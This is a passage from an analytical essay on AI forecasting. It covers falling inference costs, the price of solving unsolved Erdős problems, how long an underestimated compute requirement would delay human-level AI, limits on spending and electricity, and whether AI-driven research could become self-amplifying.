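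The cost has fallen for several reasons. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation), teach models to reason more briefly, run them with more efficient software and buy better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

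Gundlach and colleagues measured the same trend more systematically, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for the models that offered the best value at the time. They estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions, 11.7-fold on competition maths and 4.7-fold on programming tasks. The programming estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

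They also found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the best model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one. That is why costs rise for a buyer who always wants the newest ability, even as last year's ability gets cheaper.

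A broader study found a much slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 test scores, adjusting for ability much as statisticians adjust computer prices for faster processors. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale.

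The price per token can be misleading if models write more tokens to finish a task, so Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks. Zhu could not establish whether that price was rising or falling. The central estimate shows a rise or a fall depending on the method, and every margin of error includes no change. One reason for the uncertainty is that Zhu had only one count of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew the completed-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

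Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the lowest cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI used to trace those lowest costs, so they cannot confirm or refute this estimate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Reaching a given capability | 5 to 10 times |
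| Gundlach and colleagues, science | Reaching a given test score | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, maths | Reaching a given test score | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completing tasks by the cheapest route | 13 times |
| Zhu, per token | Posted prices across the market, adjusted for ability | 1.7 times (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, per task | Completing a fixed set of tasks | Not established |

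Zhu's figure differs from the others partly because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose, because they can switch to whichever model offers the best value. But even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than prices in the other studies, which covered different periods and levels of ability. The faster estimates are more relevant to when AI will become cheaper than a worker, because that depends on the price of the cheapest adequate model.

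They may still be too optimistic about real jobs. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on tests but tend to be less dependable elsewhere, and that models below some size may be unable to do general work of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This fits a pattern in which a new ability gets cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later.

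### Two solved problems for $20,000

Attempts at unsolved mathematics problems give an idea of what the newest AI abilities cost. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

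The test's first run included five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in about 15 hours each, and the other four models solved none. The whole run cost about $20,000, nearly all of it for failed attempts, so the full price was about $10,000 per solution. The two successful attempts alone cost $218 and $247. At $120 an hour, $247 would pay an engineer for about two hours.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different setups:

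| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It failed to solve the other 63 problems in 172 attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts, or $44,000 per problem solved. That average is more than 30 times the cost of the most expensive success. Spending eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems. This is consistent with diminishing returns to extra inference compute, though it was not a controlled experiment.

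Even $44,000 is a reasonable price for such work. It would pay an engineer at $120 an hour for about nine weeks, and professional mathematicians had failed to solve these problems over a much longer time. But nobody knew in advance which five problems Astra could solve, so a buyer who needed the answer to one of the other 63 would have paid for several attempts without getting a solution.

The test also makes the mathematics look more expensive than it is. An AI system has to write its proof in Lean, and sometimes has to rebuild known results that nobody has translated into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, its argument took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) says that scores on the test may therefore substantially understate what models can do. It also notes that companies announce their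 successes but rarely say how many attempts they made or what they spent, so their results reveal little about cost.

By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. These show that the $300 limit stopped some models short of what AI could do, but not how much further a larger budget can go, because the cost of the proofs is not public.

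### How long a high price lasts

If a human-level system is too expensive when it first appears, the delay before it can compete with people depends on how far its price has to fall and how fast it falls:

> years of delay = ln(first price ÷ human price) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

| First price, relative to a person | Falling 1.7-fold a year | Falling fivefold | Falling tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
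| 10 times | 4.3 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 8.7 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 13 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 14,000 times | 18 years | 5.9 years | 4.1 years |

The last row shows the gap implied by the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain. Most of the evidence on hourly costs suggests a starting gap nearer the top of the table. If costs fall from there at the rates studies have found for the cheapest adequate models, high running costs would delay competition with human labour by one to four years.

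The delay could be longer. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, while chip rents rose. Even if rents never fall again, the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms would close a hundredfold gap in about four years. But that gain comes from tests, and nobody has measured it for complete jobs. Low prices would also not help everyone at once if, as Erdil expects, the world has too few chips to run AI on the scale of the human workforce.

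The formula applies only once a system can do the whole job. If that system is too expensive to use, its owner can wait for running costs to fall, but lower prices alone will not give a model that fails on month-long projects the longer time horizon it needs. High running costs are therefore a good reason to expect a gap of a few years between the first human-level system and its widespread use. They are a good reason to expect the first system itself to arrive late only if building it takes far more reinforcement learning than developers can pay for, and there is still too little evidence to tell whether it does.

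## How much delay and expense an underestimate would cause

If forecasters have set the compute requirement too low, human-level AI will arrive late, and the delay will last until developers have made up the difference. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, developers have gᵗ times as much. If the forecast was too low by k orders of magnitude, they need 10ᵏ times as much, so:

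> years of delay = k ÷ log₁₀(g)

The table uses three growth rates. The first is the recent rate. The second is the rate if spending on the largest training runs stops growing but algorithms still improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold. The third is the rate if chips alone improve.

| True requirement, relative to the forecast | Recent growth (10.7 times a year) | Flat spending (4.2 times) | Better chips only (1.4 times) |
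|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 21 years |
| 1 million times | 5.8 years | 9.6 years | 41 years |
| 1 billion times | 8.7 years | 14 years | 62 years |

An error of a factor of a million could therefore cost six years or forty-one, depending on what keeps growing.

The figure of 1.4 for the yearly gain in chips' compute per dollar is a reasonable middle estimate. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at 1.5 times a year, and Erdil's twenty-year projection implies about 1.33. Between Nvidia's H100 and its GB300, which came out about three years later, the gain averaged 1.3 times a year. However, chip rents rose during 2026, so renters are not currently seeing this gain.

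The recent rate is much less certain than a figure like 10.7 suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly growth of training compute between 2022 and 2024, which runs from 1.5 times to 11.8 times. If algorithmic progress also contributes a threefold gain each year, a million-fold underestimate would mean a delay of about nine years at the low end of that interval and about four at the high end.

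A developer with a fixed budget could also accumulate several years of computation for one run. Lu's formula for how much compute accumulates when spending is flat and efficiency improves implies that this would shorten the 21 years in the last column to about 17. Accumulating compute helps little when efficiency improves quickly, because the latest year then adds more compute than all the earlier years combined.

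### What the wait costs

The first column has the shortest delays because developers keep spending more. Physical compute for the largest runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If chips account for a factor of 1.4, the cost of a run grows about 2.6-fold a year. If a forecaster expected a $1 billion run to be enough but the true requirement is 1,000 times higher, the run that succeeds will cost about $16 billion. If the requirement is a million times higher, the run will cost about $250 billion, close to the 1% of American output that Cotra took as a limit.

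With flat spending, the successful run still costs $1 billion but comes later. Spending an extra $15 billion would bring it about two years sooner for the thousandfold error, and an extra $249 billion would bring it about four years sooner for the million-fold error. The final run is also only part of the cost. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, a developer whose final run cost $250 billion would spend $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion on research compute in total.

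Building data centres for the whole industry costs far more than any one training run. The four largest buyers of data-centre hardware plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024. If their spending kept growing at that pace, it would total about $7 trillion over the three years that a thousandfold underestimate would add. The data centres would serve customers in the meantime, so most of that money would not be wasted. But investors who expected to own human-level AI by then would have paid trillions of dollars for something less valuable.

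### The record of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how much the growth rate matters. Scott Alexander examined it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 report card by John Crox on a later version of the model. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it had grown 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the observed growth in physical compute alone.)

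Alexander says Cotra's forecast involved crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving a date in the early 2040s, or less than 12 years at 10.7-fold, giving a date in the early 2030s. Cotra's median was later, around 2053, partly because she expected spending to reach a limit and growth to slow.

The later model gives a cleaner comparison. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, added the effect of AI speeding up research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox then replaced the growth rates with measured ones and got 2030. The change in growth rates accounts for 13 of the 23 years between the first date and the last.

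Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200%. She was close on spending and chip prices, but didn't account for longer training runs. Dividing the totals by the algorithmic gains suggests that she expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold, compared with the 3.6-fold that Epoch AI measured.

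Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can improve results on a narrow test more easily than they can improve whatever a transformative model needs. Her argument was sensible, but Alexander says later work found that the measured rate can vary by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with few improvements left to find. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

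This record corrects her growth rate but doesn't confirm her estimate of the computing required. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no result to compare with her figure of twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander points out that the revised date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but their expectations are also forecasts, and many of those people have seen the same growth figures. Her estimate could still be a thousand times too low, in which case the revised date is about three years too early if growth continues, or five if spending stops growing.

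For a forecaster in 2020, the growth rate mattered more than the computing requirement. At Cotra's growth rate, raising the requirement a thousandfold would have moved the forecast date by about five years, less than half the shift that Crox got by correcting the growth rate.

### How long spending can keep growing

World output is about $120 trillion a year. If data-centre investment rose to a tenth of that, it would be $12 trillion, about 16 times what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026, or only 1.2 orders of magnitude more. At the pace of the last two years, their spending would reach $12 trillion in about five years. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and their spending keeps growing at that slower rate, it would take about nine years.

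Spending on a single training run can grow faster than total investment, because even a run the size of Grok 4's costs less than a thousandth of one year's investment. The earlier comparison of run sizes showed that concentrating hardware on one run could add one order of magnitude, or possibly one and a half. Combined with growth in total investment, this would allow spending on the largest run to rise by 2.2 to 2.7 orders of magnitude. If that spending grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach this limit in five to seven years, or in three or four if total investment levelled off at $1 trillion.

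A tenth of world output is a very generous limit. The money has to come from investors or customers, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that AI companies still rely mainly on outside investment. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. A 0.8% rise in world output would be about $1 trillion a year, only slightly more than the four companies are already investing. The executives may be wrong, and AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. But investment of $12 trillion a year would require AI to have a far larger effect on the economy than the executives expect.

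Chip production is growing fast enough to sustain the boom for now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and a more powerful design accounted for the rest of the increase. This growth is uneven around the world. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest one in the United States.

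Electricity sets a firmer limit on a single run. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's. If each H100 reaches 35% of its peak speed, and draws one kilowatt including its share of cooling and other equipment, that run would need 330 million H100s for 100 days. Nvidia would take more than sixteen years to sell that many at its latest rate. Running them would take 330 gigawatts, about two-thirds of average US electricity use. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take 33 gigawatts, which is very demanding but easier to imagine. More efficient chips and longer runs would lower these figures, but the physical compute in a run can probably grow only 100- to 1,000-fold before it needs a large share of a big country's power supply.

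Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than an eighth of what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026 alone, so the opposition has slowed construction without stopping it.

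*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In those projections, growth continues at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

The flat-spending column in the first table assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Estimates of the true rate differ widely, partly because some cover only pre-training while others include everything developers do to improve a model. The table below shows how long it would take to make up a thousandfold or millionfold underestimate at each rate, if spending stays flat and chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

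| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Delay, 1,000 times | Delay, 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 9.3 years | 19 years |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| Pre-training, Epoch AI in 2024 | 3 times | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |
| All methods, Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| All methods, Epoch AI essay of 2026 | 10 times | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |

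MacAskill and Moorhouse get a total close to the last row by multiplying the threefold gain in pre-training by Anthropic's informal estimate of a further threefold gain from later improvements, such as better tools and prompting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of prediction error, and also found somewhat faster progress than earlier studies.

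The first two rows come from research on where the gains originate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

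Much larger gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and Hoffmann's better split between model size and data. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the better split a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

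If this is right, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is a delayed benefit of larger budgets. A developer who stopped buying more compute would stop collecting it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

> capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is algorithm quality. Better algorithms raise capability while A is smaller than T, but once A exceeds T, further improvements have no effect until someone buys more compute.

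There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to work with. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. One measurement suggests that such methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

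Erdil argues that slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the main constraint on finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress speeds up and slows down in proportion to the growth in compute. Applying that assumption to the figures above gives a middle case. If spending is flat and compute grows only because chips improve 1.4-fold a year, algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute grows 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 11 years to make up for a thousandfold underestimate and 22 years for a millionfold one.

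Whitfill and colleagues used their model to predict METR's time horizon. The model implies that if compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast. They checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the AI models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, though the curve flattened somewhat at the top. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the predicted date for AI to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

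Those dates already look late, because if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass a working month in 2027. The pattern in the delays is still useful, though. More demanding targets slipped further because developers would cover more of the distance to them after growth had slowed. An underestimate of the compute requirement causes delay in the same way, because developers would reach the actual requirement during the period of slow growth instead of the fast one.

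### AI that speeds up AI research

All these delays could shrink if AI systems take over much of the research. Better algorithms would make the systems more capable, and more capable systems would find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed one:

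> (algorithmic gain per unit of research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set the first quantity to one, because algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the third from Epoch AI's capability index, which rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, or 6.5 points for every increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% or so more productive.

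To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

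The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and staff who work faster still have to wait for experiments to run. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be 2% to 4% a point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, the recent rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold.

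The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the Epoch AI essay's guess, the first quantity doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster now. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

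A steady trend in capability doesn't rule out a self-amplifying loop of AI self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. Similarly, each case in an epidemic can lead to more than one new case while the total is still small.

There is better evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to make a small language model train faster, a task on which human programmers also compete. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more as spending rose, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The plotted result for the agents came from a single run on one narrow problem, and better models may search further before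 they get stuck. *Lossy self-improvement*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this kind of friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because agents increasingly repeat each other's work as their numbers grow.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much could happen if these obstacles proved weak. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite on paper within six years. No real economy can do that, but the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. However, the simulation applies only if AI can already do all software research with the compute available. If the underestimate concerns the abilities needed for that research, such as judging which ideas are worth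 testing, the loop can't start until developers have made up much of the difference by ordinary means.

In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing at three times its recent rate by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. At that rate, developers would make up a million-fold underestimate in about two years.

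### When a delay outlasts the boom

Without such an acceleration, the delay depends on how much of the gap developers can close before spending levels off. In the next table's scenarios, effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year for either three more years, which fits total investment levelling off near $1 trillion, or six, which fits investment approaching a tenth of world output. After that, spending is flat, and algorithms either keep improving threefold a year or slow down in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

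| True requirement, relative to the forecast | Three more years of fast growth | Six more years of fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 million times | 8 to 14 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 billion times | 12 to 25 years | 10 to 16 years |

Where a cell gives a range, the first figure assumes that algorithms keep their pace.

An underestimate of up to three orders of magnitude would therefore cause only a short delay, even if the spending boom ends fairly soon. Between three and six, the delay depends mainly on whether AI earns enough to pay for continued growth. Beyond about six, the boom would end before developers had enough computing power, even on generous assumptions about funding, and they would have to wait, possibly for decades, for better algorithms or cheaper chips. Power shortages could make that happen with a smaller underestimate.

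The table applies to someone who expected the largest runs of 2026 to be enough. Later forecasts are more sensitive to an underestimate because they already count on some of the fast growth. A forecaster who expected success in 2029, for example, has counted on three years of it. If the boom ends that year, slow growth has to close all of the remaining gap, and a thousandfold underestimate adds 5 to 11 years instead of three.

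Besiroglu's nine orders of magnitude refer to physical compute. He counted how much physical compute accompanied each past advance, and better algorithms were already contributing to those advances, so future algorithmic progress can't be subtracted from his figure as it can from Cotra's. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, an increase of nine orders of magnitude would take 16 years. The final run would need hundreds of thousands of times as much electricity as the 330 gigawatts calculated above, unless chips became far more efficient.
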